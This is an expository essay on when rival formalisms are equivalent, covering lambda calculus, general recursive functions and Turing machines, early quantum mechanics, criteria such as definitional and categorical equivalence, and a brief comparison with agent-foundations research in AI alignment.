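# When rival formalisms turn out to be equivalent: models of computation, early quantum mechanics and theories of agency

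## What it means for two formalisms to be equivalent

A formalism is a precise mathematical language, with its own basic objects and rules, for describing a subject. People sometimes propose very different formalisms for the same subject, and it can take a proof to show that they agree. A well-known case comes from the 1930s, when logicians wanted an exact definition of an effectively calculable function, meaning one whose values a person could work out by following a fixed routine. Alonzo Church offered one definition in the lambda calculus, a notation for defining and applying functions, and another using systems of equations. Alan Turing's definition used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unbounded tape. Proofs showed that all three definitions describe the same functions.

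Physicists had met a similar case a decade earlier. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed matrix mechanics, a quantum theory built from infinite arrays of numbers. Within a year Erwin Schrödinger developed wave mechanics, a quantum theory built around a differential equation for a wave. Zalamea (2016) recounts in *Chasing Individuation* that the two theories gave the same energy levels for the systems physicists had tried. In 1926 Schrödinger argued that they were mathematically identical.

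"Equivalent" covers several relations, some much stronger than others, and the logicians and the physicists did not claim quite the same one.

### Picking out the same things

Two definitions are extensionally equivalent when they pick out exactly the same things, even if they describe them differently. "The sum of the first n odd numbers" and "n times n" describe different calculations but give the same value for every n (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4 × 4). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) applies the term to Church's and Turing's proposals, which concern the same class of functions of positive integers. The proposals still differ in meaning, because Turing's is about machines and Church's is not. Logicians call this kind of difference intensional. In *Computability and Recursion*, the logician Robert Soare thinks that his colleagues have neglected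 it and recommends that they stop using "recursive", a word for definitions by equations, as a synonym for "computable".

Extensional equivalence is simple to state when both definitions concern the same kind of object, but often they don't. A Turing machine acts on strings of symbols, so using it on whole numbers requires an encoding, a rule for writing numbers as strings. Boker and Dershowitz (2008) stress how sensitive comparisons are to the choice of encoding. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. But an extreme encoding could start each program's string with 1 if the program stops and 0 if it runs forever. A machine could then answer the question by reading one symbol, because the encoding, which no Turing machine could carry out, already contains the answer.

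The natural remedy is to require that the encoding follow a routine a person could carry out, but this brings back the informal notion that the definitions were meant to make exact. Boker and Dershowitz argue in *How to Compare the Power of Computational Models?* that no satisfactory general framework exists for comparing models of computation over arbitrary domains. The usual encodings for the classical definitions, such as writing the number 5 as five strokes, are harmless, but the problem matters for any newer pair of formalisms whose objects are very different from each other.

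### Translating in one direction and in both

A translation is a rule that turns every object or statement of one formalism into one of another while preserving the relevant properties. For models of computation, the relevant property is usually the function that a program computes. *Comparing Computational Power* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2005) describes the standard practice of comparing models by simulation, under which the lambda calculus is at least as powerful as the recursive functions because it can simulate all of them. Showing that the two are equally powerful also requires a simulation in the other direction.

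Equivalence between theories made up of statements depends on truth or provability. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews the standard way of making two-way translation exact, which logicians call definitional equivalence. A theory here consists of a vocabulary and some axioms. We add each theory's vocabulary to the other, defining each new word in terms of the old ones. The theories are definitionally equivalent if, for some choice of definitions, exactly the same sentences can be proved in both enlarged theories.

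Orderings give a small example. One theory uses the symbol < and has two axioms: nothing is less than itself, and if x < y and y < z then x < z. Another uses ≤, with the axioms that x ≤ x, that x ≤ y and y ≤ x together imply x = y, and that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z. If we define x ≤ y in the < theory as "x < y or x = y", and x < y in the ≤ theory as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", each theory can prove the other's axioms and definition. The choice between < and ≤ is not a disagreement about orderings.

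If one formalism can be translated into another but not the reverse, the first is a special case of the second. The primitive recursive functions are the usual example. They are built from a few basic functions by composition and by a restricted form of recursion, in which the value at x + 1 depends on the value at x. Every primitive recursive function is recursive, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann found a calculable function that is not primitive recursive, so the containment is strict. Strict containment alone does not prove that one formalism is only a special case of another, because an infinite collection can match a proper part of itself one for one, as the whole numbers match the even numbers when n is paired with 2n. The proof must also rule out any translation back.

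Isomorphism is at the strict end of the range of equivalences. It is a one-to-one pairing of the objects of two structures under which every operation and relation on one side matches one on the other. The logarithm is an isomorphism between the positive numbers with multiplication and all real numbers with addition, because log(ab) = log a + log b and exponentials undo logarithms. Slide rules worked because of this. The pairing is an isomorphism only for the structure named. It does not carry over to adding the positive numbers, since log(a + b) has no simple expression in log a and log b.

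### One plane, two coordinate systems

Points in the plane show the same effect in more detail. Cartesian coordinates label a point by its horizontal and vertical distances from an origin, (x, y). Polar coordinates label it by its distance r from the origin and the angle θ between the horizontal axis and the line to the point. Polar coordinates convert to Cartesian by x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. In the other direction, r = √(x² + y²), and θ is the angle whose cosine is x/r and whose sine is y/r. The point (1, 1) becomes (√2, 45°). An equation for a curve in one system can also be translated into the other: the circle x² + y² = 4 is r = 2, and the vertical line x = 1 is r cos θ = 1.

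So the same points and the same figures survive the translation in both directions. Ease of calculation does not.

| Operation | Cartesian | Polar |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by α about the origin | (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α) | (r, θ + α) |
| Shift by a to the right, b upwards | (x + a, y + b) | new distance √((r cos θ + a)² + (r sin θ + b)²), and a new angle to work out |
| Label of the origin | (0, 0) | (0, θ) for any θ at all |

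Adding arrows from the origin entry by entry works in Cartesian coordinates but not in polar ones. For example, the arrows to the Cartesian points (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the arrow to (1, 1). Their polar coordinates are (1, 0°) and (1, 90°), and adding these entry by entry gives (2, 90°), which is the Cartesian point (0, 2). There is a correct polar formula for addition, but a person who worked only in polar coordinates might never think of addition as a basic operation.

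The last row of the table shows a different sort of loss. At the origin r is 0, so the formulas that use x/r and y/r divide by zero and the angle is undefined. The polar label (0, 30°) converts to Cartesian (0, 0), and the 30° cannot be recovered. Elsewhere the problem is milder, since a point merely has more than one label, such as (1, 20°) and (1, 380°). Restricting angles to a single turn removes the duplicates but introduces a jump, because the angle of a point moving up across the horizontal axis to the right of the origin goes from nearly 360° to 0°.

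We can get a perfect correspondence by leaving out the origin and restricting the angle, or by keeping all the labels and treating those for the same point as equivalent. Physicists often make the second choice. In electromagnetism they can describe a situation by its fields or by quantities called potentials, and many different potentials give the same fields. A strict reading of definitional equivalence, which requires a unique translation each way, would make the two descriptions rival theories. But physicists use them interchangeably, because they treat potentials that give the same fields as descriptions of one physical situation. Weatherall therefore proposed a looser test: translating a model of one theory (a mathematical structure that satisfies it) into the other theory and back should give an equivalent model, though not necessarily the identical one.

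Category theory makes this exact. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows. Here the objects are the models of a theory and the arrows are the maps that preserve their structure. A functor carries objects to objects and arrows to arrows and respects composition. Two categories are equivalent when there is a functor between them that is:

- full: every arrow between the images of two objects comes from an arrow between the objects themselves;
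- faithful: different arrows between the same two objects stay different;
- essentially surjective: every object in the target category is isomorphic to the image of something.

In the coordinate example, let the objects of one category be polar labels and those of the other be points. If arrows join all the labels of each point, the functor from labels to points passes all three tests. Without the arrow from (0, 30°) to (0, 50°), the functor is not full. Mathematicians call a functor that fails one of the tests forgetful, and the way it fails shows what the translation loses, which here is the arbitrary choice of label.

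The verdict then depends on an earlier choice of which arrows to include, and no theorem settles that choice. Weatherall gives Newtonian gravity as a contested case. In the standard version a gravitational field accelerates bodies, while in a geometrised version there is no such field and bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. A 1965 result by Andrzej Trautman provides a translation that preserves masses and trajectories, but it maps several standard models to one geometrised model. Whether the versions are equivalent depends on whether those standard models describe different situations. The test may also be too easy to pass. The philosopher Laurenz Hudetz has pointed out that any category of models is equivalent to a copy whose objects are featureless points, with arrows chosen to fit, though the copy is hardly a theory of anything. This resembles the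 rigged encoding of programs, and Hudetz proposes requiring that the translation rebuild each model from the materials of its counterpart. Sarita Rosenstock's more relaxed approach seems the most useful in practice. It starts with two theories of independent interest and a proposed relation between them, and uses the three tests to find out what the relation preserves.

### Same predictions

Two physical theories are empirically equivalent when they apply to the same situations and always yield the same predictions. Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity are not, because they predict measurably different orbits for Mercury. Positivist philosophers held that empirical equivalence is the only kind of equivalence. According to *Respecting Boundaries* (2023), most philosophers now regard it as necessary but not sufficient for full equivalence, since theories with the same predictions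 may still differ about what exists or what the laws are. The usual example is Bohmian mechanics, which arguably makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, but whose particles always have definite positions and whose laws are deterministic.

Philosophers disagree about how much of a gap this leaves. John Norton has argued that two theories that no observation could distinguish would have to be so closely related that we should either call them the same theory or prefer the one with less superfluous structure. Empirical equivalence is also hard to establish, because it requires a way to describe experiments that doesn't already belong to one of the theories. The agreement of matrix and wave mechanics on some energy levels fell short of empirical equivalence, because it covered only one kind of quantity in a few systems.

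Formal translation is also not enough for equivalence if the two formalisms describe different things. The same mathematics describes the jittering of a pollen grain in water and the movement of stock prices, and replacing "position" with "price" throughout turns one theory into the other, but they are different theories. Kevin Coffey and others conclude that equivalence is a matter of interpretation, which formal criteria cannot settle. Weatherall agrees that interpretation matters but replies that appealing to it may only postpone the problem, since one must then say when two interpretations are the same.

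*Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks the formal criteria from strongest to weakest: logical equivalence (same vocabulary, same theorems), definitional equivalence, Morita equivalence (which allows for theories with different classes of object) and categorical equivalence. The literature contains no plausible criterion between categorical and empirical equivalence.

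### Matching a definition and matching an idea

A proof that two formal definitions are equivalent does not show that either captures the informal notion that prompted it. It is a mathematical theorem that the λ-definable functions (those that a term of the lambda calculus expresses) are exactly the Turing-computable ones. The Church–Turing thesis claims that these are also exactly the effectively calculable functions, and effective calculability is an informal notion. Half of the thesis is easy to establish, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out a Turing machine's instructions, so whatever the machine computes is effectively calculable. The other half, that Turing machines can compute every function a routine can calculate, needs an argument about what a routine can be.

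Church presented his proposal as a definition. Emil Post, who independently developed a similar formalism, objected that doing so "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Agreement between definitions is some evidence that they are correct, particularly when people reach them by different routes, but they could all be wrong in the same way, as Kurt Gödel evidently thought. Soare reports that Gödel remained unconvinced by Church's thesis, even though the formal definitions coincided, until Turing's analysis of a human calculator persuaded him.

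Soare thinks that logicians should now adopt Turing's thesis as a definition, as mathematicians did with earlier proposals of this kind. The modern definition of a continuous function was once a claim about the intuitive idea of a curve without breaks, and the definition of a curve's length as a limit of sums of straight segments was once a claim about intuitive length. A senior logician objected to the analogy because a moment's thought shows that the definition of continuity is right, whereas it takes a lot of thought to see that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm. Soare replied that Descartes believed nobody could ever know the relation between curved and straight lines, so the length of a curve was hardly obvious to him. This seems right as history, and it suggests that a thesis can become secure enough to serve as a definition. It doesn't justify the same step in a young subject,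 where the informal notion is still in dispute.

### Theories of agency

Agent foundations is such a subject. It is the part of AI alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend) that seeks a mathematical theory of agents: what they are, and how they could form beliefs, concepts and goals. Its researchers work in several mathematical languages partly because they start from different problems. An agent in a world too large for it to model completely needs a way to hold incomplete beliefs, which infra-Bayesianism represents as sets of probability distributions rather than a single one. Other theories address how an agent could divide its observations into concepts. Researchers also have no settled view of what they are studying. Alex Altair writes in the essay *Agent foundations* that they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.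 Even a single system can have several descriptions. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* gives the example of a hypothetical, fully automated firm that one can analyse as a market, as a system that predicts its own inputs, or as a maximiser of some utility function.

Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, where a good definition let mathematicians make progress without going back to experiments. A commenter on the essay replied that computation may be a one-off, an intuitive idea that happened to formalise unusually well, and that people forget the many ideas that never did. The disagreement is partly about what made the equivalences of 1926 and the 1930s possible, and whether theories of agency show anything like them.

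## Lambda calculus and recursive functions, 1932 to 1936

Around 1930 Alonzo Church was building a new system of logic, not trying to define the calculable functions. He hoped the system would serve as a foundation for mathematics and avoid the paradoxes that had troubled set theory. Bertrand Russell had blocked those paradoxes by sorting objects into types, and Church wanted another way. He published the system in 1932 and 1933. Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* quotes a letter of July 1932 in which Church discussed whether it might contain a contradiction. He wrote that the only evidence for the consistency of *Principia Mathematica*, the system of Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, was that people had used it for years without finding a contradiction, and that the same amount of work with his own system would give the same amount of evidence.

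In 1934 Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, two of Church's students, proved that his system was inconsistent, so every statement that could be written in it had a proof. They used a version of Richard's paradox. Suppose we list every function that a language can define, and define a new function whose value at n differs from the value of the nth function at n. The new function can't be on the list, yet we have just defined it in the language. Church had suspected that his logic might escape Gödel's 1931 theorem that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove its own consistency. Kleene (1981) remarks in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that Church was right, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

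The part of the system that survived, a notation for functions with rules for calculating in it, became the lambda calculus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Church isolated this part in 1935 and proved it consistent.

### Terms and reduction

Ordinary notation does not distinguish a function from its values. In Kleene's example, the expression x⁴ + 3x² + 2 stands for a number that depends on x in "x⁴ + 3x² + 2 is not less than 2", but for the function itself in "x⁴ + 3x² + 2 is even" (meaning that x and −x give the same value). Church wrote the function with a λ in front, and the modern form is λx. x⁴ + 3x² + 2. To apply it to 2, we replace x with 2 and get 30.

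The pure calculus drops the numbers and the arithmetic and keeps only three kinds of term:

- a variable, such as x;
- λx. M, the function that takes x to M, where M is a term;
- M N, the function M applied to the argument N, where M and N are terms.

Every function takes one argument. For two arguments, Church used an idea of the logician Moses Schönfinkel. The term λx.λy. M takes x and returns a function that takes y, so M N P means that M takes N and the result takes P. In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, Church (1941) describes a function as a rule that comes first, and its possible arguments are whatever the rule applies to. This allows a function to take itself as an argument, which most mathematicians of the time would have ruled out. For example, λx. x returns whatever it receives, so applying it to itself gives λx. x.

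Calculation consists of one step, called reduction, in which (λx. M) N becomes M with N in place of x. We may also rename a variable that a λ governs, and sometimes we must. For example, substituting directly in (λx.λy. x) y gives λy. y, which returns its argument, instead of a function that always returns the outer y. Renaming the inner y to z first gives the correct result, λz. y.

A term with no reductions left is in normal form. Some terms never reach one, such as (λx. x x) (λx. x x), which reduces to itself forever. Church and Rosser proved that a term has at most one normal form, apart from renaming, so the order of the steps can't change the final answer.

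In Church's original version, λx. M counted as a term only if x occurred in M, so no function could ignore its argument. The explanations below use the simpler version without this restriction, except where the restriction affected what Kleene had to do.

### Numbers as repeated application

The calculus has no numbers, so Church had to choose terms to play their part. He let the numeral n mean "apply f n times":

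- 1 is λf.λx. f x
- 2 is λf.λx. f (f x)
- 3 is λf.λx. f (f (f x))

Church began at 1. Zero would be λf.λx. x, which ignores f, and his version did not allow it.

The successor function, which adds one, is S = λn.λf.λx. f (n f x). It applies f n times and then once more. To add n to m we apply S to m n times, so addition is λm.λn. n S m. The calculation of 2 + 3 begins like this:

| Term | What the step does |
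|---|---|
| (λm.λn. n S m) 2 3 | applies addition to 2 and 3 |
| (λn. n S 2) 3 | puts 2 for m |
| 3 S 2 | puts 3 for n |
| (λf.λx. f (f (f x))) S 2 | writes out the numeral 3 |
| (λx. S (S (S x))) 2 | puts S for f |
| S (S (S 2)) | puts 2 for x |

To compute S 2, we substitute the numeral 2 for n in S, which gives λf.λx. f (2 f x). Since 2 f x reduces to f (f x), the term reduces to λf.λx. f (f (f x)), which is 3. Applying S twice more gives 4 and then 5.

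A term λ-defines a function if, when applied to the numeral for any number, it reduces to the numeral for the function's value at that number. The terms above λ-define successor and addition, the only examples Church had when he taught the system in the autumn of 1931. He defined multiplication and subtraction with a further symbol from his full logic, meaning "the x such that".

### The predecessor function

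In January 1932 Kleene set out to develop arithmetic in Church's system. To prove the axiom that two numbers with the same successor are equal, he wanted a term for the predecessor function, which subtracts one. This is hard because a numeral can only repeat an operation. Repeating S makes a number larger, but none of the terms so far undoes an application.

Kleene quickly found other terms to represent the numbers, which made the predecessor easy to define. Church rejected them because he had chosen his own numerals to make repetition easy, as in the definition of addition. Kleene went back to Church's numerals, and in late January or early February, in a dentist's office, he saw that he could define the predecessor if the repeated function also kept the number from one step earlier.

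In the modern version the record is a pair. We start with (0, 0) and repeat the step that turns (a, b) into (b, b + 1). This gives (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. After n steps the first entry is n − 1. The pair (a, b) can be written as the term λs. s a b. Applying it to λa.λb. a picks out a, and applying it to λa.λb. b picks out b.

Kleene used triples to define the predecessor function, because with numerals that start at 1 a pair gets one step ahead. His step turned (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1). Starting from (1, 1, 1), it produces (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on. The first entries are 1, 1, 2, which are the predecessors of 1, 2 and 3 if we let the predecessor of 1 be 1. When Kleene showed him the term, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no such term existed.

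After that, progress was fast. Repeating the predecessor gives subtraction, which makes it possible to compare numbers. The same method handles primitive recursion. The factorial computation starts with (0, 1) and repeats the step that turns (k, v) into (k + 1, (k + 1) × v). Three steps give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the second entry of the last pair is 3! = 6.

Definition by cases was another problem. A term that returns A for the input 1 and B for the input 2 has to discard whichever it doesn't return, and Church's version forbade functions that ignore an argument. During a concert at Princeton that spring, Kleene worked out how to break the unwanted term into pieces that cancel each other out.

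### Searching without a limit

Kleene kept looking for calculable functions that might not be λ-definable. One idea was minimisation, which finds the least number with a given property by testing each number in turn. Primitive recursion can do this if we know in advance how far to look, but often we don't. For example, nobody knows whether the search for the first number y above x such that y and y + 2 are both prime always ends.

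To write such a search as a term, we need something that can call itself. Let W be any term, and consider

F = (λx. W (x x)) (λx. W (x x)).

One reduction puts the right-hand bracket in place of x in the left-hand one, and the result is W F. So F reduces to W applied to F itself. Terms with this property are called fixed points of W. For a search, let "true" be λa.λb. a and "false" be λa.λb. b, so that "true" picks the first of the two terms after it and "false" picks the second. Then take

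W = λs.λd.λk. (d k) k (s d (S k)).

Here d is a test and k is the number we have reached. With this W, the term F d k reduces to k if k passes the test, and to F d (S k) if it fails. To find the least number whose square exceeds 5, we start at 1, which fails because its square is 1. Then 2 fails because its square is 4, and 3 passes, so the calculation stops. If no number passes the test, the reductions go on forever.

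Kleene's own search term, which he named after perpetual motion, worked in Church's stricter version. By the summer of 1935 he had the general result now called the recursion theorem. For any term G there is a term F such that F applied to its arguments reduces to G applied to F and the same arguments. A definition of a function can therefore refer to the function it is defining. The theorem does not determine for which arguments the definition gives a value.

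With the search term, we can write a term that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. This term has a normal form only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a general method for telling which terms have normal forms would settle the conjecture.

### Kleene's attempt to refute the thesis

By late 1933 or early 1934 Kleene had found a term for every calculable function that he and Church had thought of, and Church proposed that the λ-definable functions are exactly the effectively calculable ones. Kleene tried to refute this with a diagonal argument. If the terms are listed as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, for example by length and then alphabetically, we can define d(n) as one more than the result of applying Tₙ to the numeral n. For every n, d differs from the nth function at n, so no term on the list defines d, and if d is calculable, Church's thesis is false.

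This argument does work against the primitive recursive functions. We can list all of their definitions, and each gives a value for every number, so d is calculable but not primitive recursive. Many λ-terms, however, define partial functions, which have values only for some arguments, because the reductions for the others never end. If Tₙ has no value at n, neither does d. So d is also a partial function, and it is λ-definable, with a term at some position k on the list. As Soare (2008) puts it in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, "the diagonal was one of the rows". At that position, d(k) = d(k) + 1. This would be a contradiction if d(k) were a number, so d has no value at k.

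We can see the same thing directly with fixed points. If W is the successor S, then F reduces to S F, then to S (S F), and so on. F equals its own successor, which no number can, but this causes no contradiction because F never reduces to a numeral.

The two obvious repairs both fail. If we listed only the terms that give a value for every number, d would always have a value and would not be λ-definable, but no routine can produce that list. If we kept the full list and let d(n) be 1 whenever Tₙ has no value at n, calculating d would require knowing whether a reduction will ever end. Church (1936) proved in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* that no λ-definable function can decide this in general.

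His proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose that some term could tell which terms have normal forms. The terms that do can be listed as A₁, A₂ and so on by running all possible calculations side by side. Let e(n) be j + 1 if Aₙ applied to n reduces to a numeral j, and 1 otherwise. With the test, e is λ-definable and has a value for every number. The term that defines e has a normal form, so it is Aₖ for some k. Then e(k) is some numeral j, but by definition it must also be j + 1, so the test cannot exist.

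Kleene wrote that he became a supporter of Church's thesis overnight, once he saw that the diagonal argument could not be carried out effectively. Soare says that the failed argument gave Kleene the recursion theorem, but Kleene dates the theorem to a year or so later, after he had rewritten his dissertation. Kleene did not use partial functions explicitly until 1938. In his 1936 paper, Church deliberately considered only functions that have a value for every argument.

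### Gödel's objection and his own definition

Around March 1934, Church proposed to Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, that effective calculability be defined as λ-definability. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel would propose any definition of effective calculability that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that λ-definability included it.

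Gödel had reason to be unconvinced. Church's evidence was that Kleene had defined every function they had tried, but nothing in the lambda calculus explained why a person following a routine could never compute a function that the calculus couldn't define. In lectures at Princeton that spring, Gödel introduced a definition of his own, though he didn't offer it as an answer to Church. He wanted to say exactly what a recursive definition is. The primitive recursive functions, which he had used in 1931, were too few because they left out Ackermann's function.

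Gödel started from an April 1931 letter from the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Herbrand suggested that a function is recursive if it is the only solution to some set of equations containing it and functions already known. This definition does not guarantee a way to calculate the function. The equation f(x) + f(x) = x + x has only one solution, f(x) = x, but finding it means solving for f, and in other cases there may be no routine for doing so. Gödel added two restrictions. The left side of each defining equation must have the function on the outside, as in f(x) = …, and each value must follow from the equations by fixed rules.

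Church's version of 1936 has two rules. We may put a numeral for a variable throughout an equation, and we may replace any part of an equation by something that another derived equation says is equal to it. A function is general recursive if there is a finite set of equations from which we can derive exactly one value for each argument. Here is a set for doubling, where S(x) means x + 1:

- d(0) = 0
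- d(S(x)) = S(S(d(x)))

To find d(2), we first put 0 for x in the second equation, which gives d(S(0)) = S(S(d(0))). By the first equation, d(0) = 0, so d(S(0)) = S(S(0)), or d(1) = 2. We then put S(0) for x in the second equation and replace d(S(0)) by S(S(0)), which gives d(S(S(0))) = S(S(S(S(0)))), or d(2) = 4.

The equations can recur in more complicated ways too. A simplified version of Ackermann's function needs only three:

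- A(0, y) = S(y)
- A(S(x), 0) = A(x, S(0))
- A(S(x), S(y)) = A(x, A(S(x), y))

The equations defining the Ackermann function A give A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2 and then A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3. They determine every other value in the same way, although the function grows faster than any primitive recursive one.

The definition requires a set of equations to yield exactly one value for every argument. This condition covers infinitely many cases, and someone might have to prove that it holds before relying on the calculation. Church acknowledged this in a footnote, where he suggested that a worried reader could insist on a constructive proof that the values exist, and left it to the reader to decide what counts as constructive.

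### Proving that the definitions agree

Church and Kleene both published proofs in 1936 that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. Church credited the result chiefly to Kleene, with parts due to himself and Rosser.

To show that every λ-definable function is recursive, we need to turn statements about terms into statements about numbers, because the equations that define recursive functions deal only with numbers. Church used a method Gödel had invented in 1931. He gave each symbol a code: 1 for λ, 11 for any opening bracket, 13 for any closing bracket, and the primes 17, 19, 23 and so on for the variables a, b, c. He then used the codes as exponents of successive primes. In Church's notation λa. a is λa[a]. Its codes are 1, 17, 11, 17, 13, so its number is 2¹ × 3¹⁷ × 5¹¹ × 7¹⁷ × 11¹³. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so we can recover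 the term from its number.

With this numbering, operations on terms become functions of numbers, and Church listed the ones he needed. There are recursive functions that:

- take the numbers of M and N to the number of M applied to N;
- take a number m to the code of the numeral for m;
- list, for any term, the numbers of all terms that we can convert it into;
- tell whether a number codes a term in normal form;
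- turn the code of a numeral back into the number it stands for.

If a term M λ-defines a function, we can find the function's value at m by applying M to the numeral for m, listing everything the result converts into, and decoding the first item in normal form, which is a numeral. The search for that item is a minimisation, and Church proved that minimising a recursive function gives another recursive function as long as the search always succeeds. It does here, because M gives a value for every number.

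In the other direction, we have to turn a set of equations into a term. Kleene already had terms for primitive recursion and for minimisation, so he looked for a way to build every general recursive function out of these. The result is his normal form theorem, which Kleene (1936) published in *General recursive functions of natural numbers*. In the improved version of 1943 it says that for every general recursive function φ there is a number e such that, for all x,

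φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).

Here μy means "the least y such that", and e codes the set of equations that defines φ. T(e, x, y) holds when y codes a complete derivation from those equations that ends with a value for φ(x), like the derivation of d(2) = 4 above. U(y) is the value in the last line of that derivation. T and U are primitive recursive because checking a given derivation requires no open-ended search, only a check that each line is one of the original equations or follows from earlier lines by the rules. T and U are also the same for every function, so only e changes.

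So every general recursive function needs at most one unlimited search, however complicated its equations are. It remains to write each piece as a term:

| Way of building a function | Equations | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | f(x) = x + 1 | S |
| Constant | f(x) = c | λx. c |
| Projection | f(x, y) = x | λx.λy. x |
| Composition | f(x) = h(g(x)) | λx. H (G x) |
| Primitive recursion | f(0) = a, f(x + 1) = g(x, f(x)) | start with the pair (0, a), turn (k, v) into (k + 1, g(k, v)) x times, and take the second entry |
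| Minimisation | f(x) = least y such that R(x, y) | λx. F (R x) 0, with F the search term |

The first five rows give terms for T and U, and the last gives the search. Combining them gives the term λx. U (F (T e x) 0) for φ. This construction uses functions that ignore their arguments, as in the rows for constants and projections. Rosser had first proved the result for the version of the calculus that allows such functions, and Kleene's proof covered the stricter version, which does not.

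Kleene later pointed out that the same method works for any of the definitions of calculability. One can number the stages of a calculation, search for the stage at which it ends, and read off the answer. The proof requires little of the formalism except that a primitive recursive rule can check each step.

### What the agreement did not settle

Although the two definitions cover the same functions, mathematicians received them differently. Kleene's audiences in 1933 to 1935 were unenthusiastic about λ-definability, and he switched to recursive functions because they were closer to ordinary mathematics. Church likewise stated his thesis for recursive functions when he presented it to the American Mathematical Society in April 1935, and his 1936 paper gives both forms.

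Church thought the equivalence strengthened his case because two very different definitions, which he considered equally natural, had turned out to coincide. He also offered a direct argument. An algorithm produces a sequence of expressions, each obtained from the earlier ones, until it reaches an answer. If we number the expressions and each step is a recursive function of those before it, the whole calculation is recursive, because a search like the one in the normal form theorem can find the answer.

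The weak point of the argument is its assumption that each step is recursive. In *Computability and Recursion*, Soare calls this the fatal weakness, because Church gave no reason why a person could not follow a routine with other kinds of steps. Church saw the difficulty, but wrote that without some such assumption it was hard to see how the notion of an algorithm could have an exact meaning.

Gödel doubted even his own definition, and wrote in 1965 that when he gave the lectures he had not been at all convinced that his concept covered every possible recursion. Hoare (2004) notes in *1936* that Gödel was unwilling to identify effective calculability with either definition. Gödel lacked an account of why the steps of a routine must be so simple, which Turing was about to supply.

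## Turing machines and the lambda calculus, 1936 to 1937

Turing came to his definition through the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described in 1928 as the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find a routine for working out whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", has a proof. Anyone who found such a routine would only have to describe it. Proving that none exists is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible routine and so needs a definition of "routine". Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such routine exists. Church published a few months earlier, and Turing learned of his work while preparing his own paper.

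### A person with pencil and paper

At the time a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a person could possibly do in the course of working out a number. He supposed that the person writes on paper ruled into squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. Children use both dimensions of the page when they write one number under another, but Turing thought the second dimension was unnecessary and replaced the page with a tape, a single row of squares. He then argued for several limits on the person:

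- There are finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ so little that nobody could tell them apart. A long numeral doesn't break this rule, since it is a sequence of simpler symbols.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- The person's attention moves at most a fixed number of squares at a time.
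- There are finitely many states of mind, because with infinitely many some would be too alike to keep apart. A person who seems to need more can write more symbols on the tape instead.
- In one step the person changes at most one symbol, in a square already in view.

The person's next action and next state of mind depend only on their current state of mind and the symbols in view.

The limit on movement is the least obvious, since we seem able to jump straight to a marked place, such as a numbered theorem in a paper. Turing replied that this works only for short numbers. To find Theorem 157767733443477, a reader has to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, which takes many simple steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint by Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, that Turing argued "much too briefly" for the tape, because it is not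 obvious that every calculation on a flat page can be moved onto a tape and still proceed by small local steps.

States of mind are harder to define precisely than squares and symbols, so Turing also gave a version of the argument without them. Suppose that after each step the person goes away and forgets everything. The person must leave a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and write the next note. The notes and the tape then hold everything that matters to the calculation. Alternatively, if there are finitely many states of mind and finitely many things the person can have in view, a finite table can list what the person does in each case, whatever the states of mind are like from the inside.

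### The machine

Turing then replaced the person with a machine. It has finitely many internal states, one for each state of mind, and a tape that never runs out. A finite table fixes what it does for each combination of state and scanned symbols. The machine only needs to scan one square at a time, because it can scan three squares, for example, one after another and enter a different state for each combination of symbols. In the final definition, a Turing machine scans a single square, may write or erase a symbol there, may move one square left or right, and may change its state.

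Turing's first example machine has four states and starts on a blank tape. In state 1 it writes 0 and moves right into state 2, and in state 2 it moves right into state 3. In state 3 it writes 1 and moves right into state 4, and in state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. The machine prints 0 1 0 1 and so on forever, on every other square, which leaves the squares between for rough notes.

In modern textbooks, a machine usually starts with its input on the tape and leaves its output there when it stops. Here is such a machine, which adds one to a binary number. It starts on the last digit and has only one working state, which corresponds to a person thinking "carry one".

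| Scanned symbol | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move one square left and continue |
| 0 | 1 | stop |
| blank | 1 | stop |

Suppose the input is 1011, which is eleven in binary. The last digit is 1, so the machine changes it to 0 and moves left, leaving 1010. The next digit is also 1, so it does the same, leaving 1000. It now scans a 0, changes it to 1 and stops. The tape reads 1100, which is twelve. If the input were 111, the machine would move past the left end of the number, find a blank and write 1 there, giving 1000.

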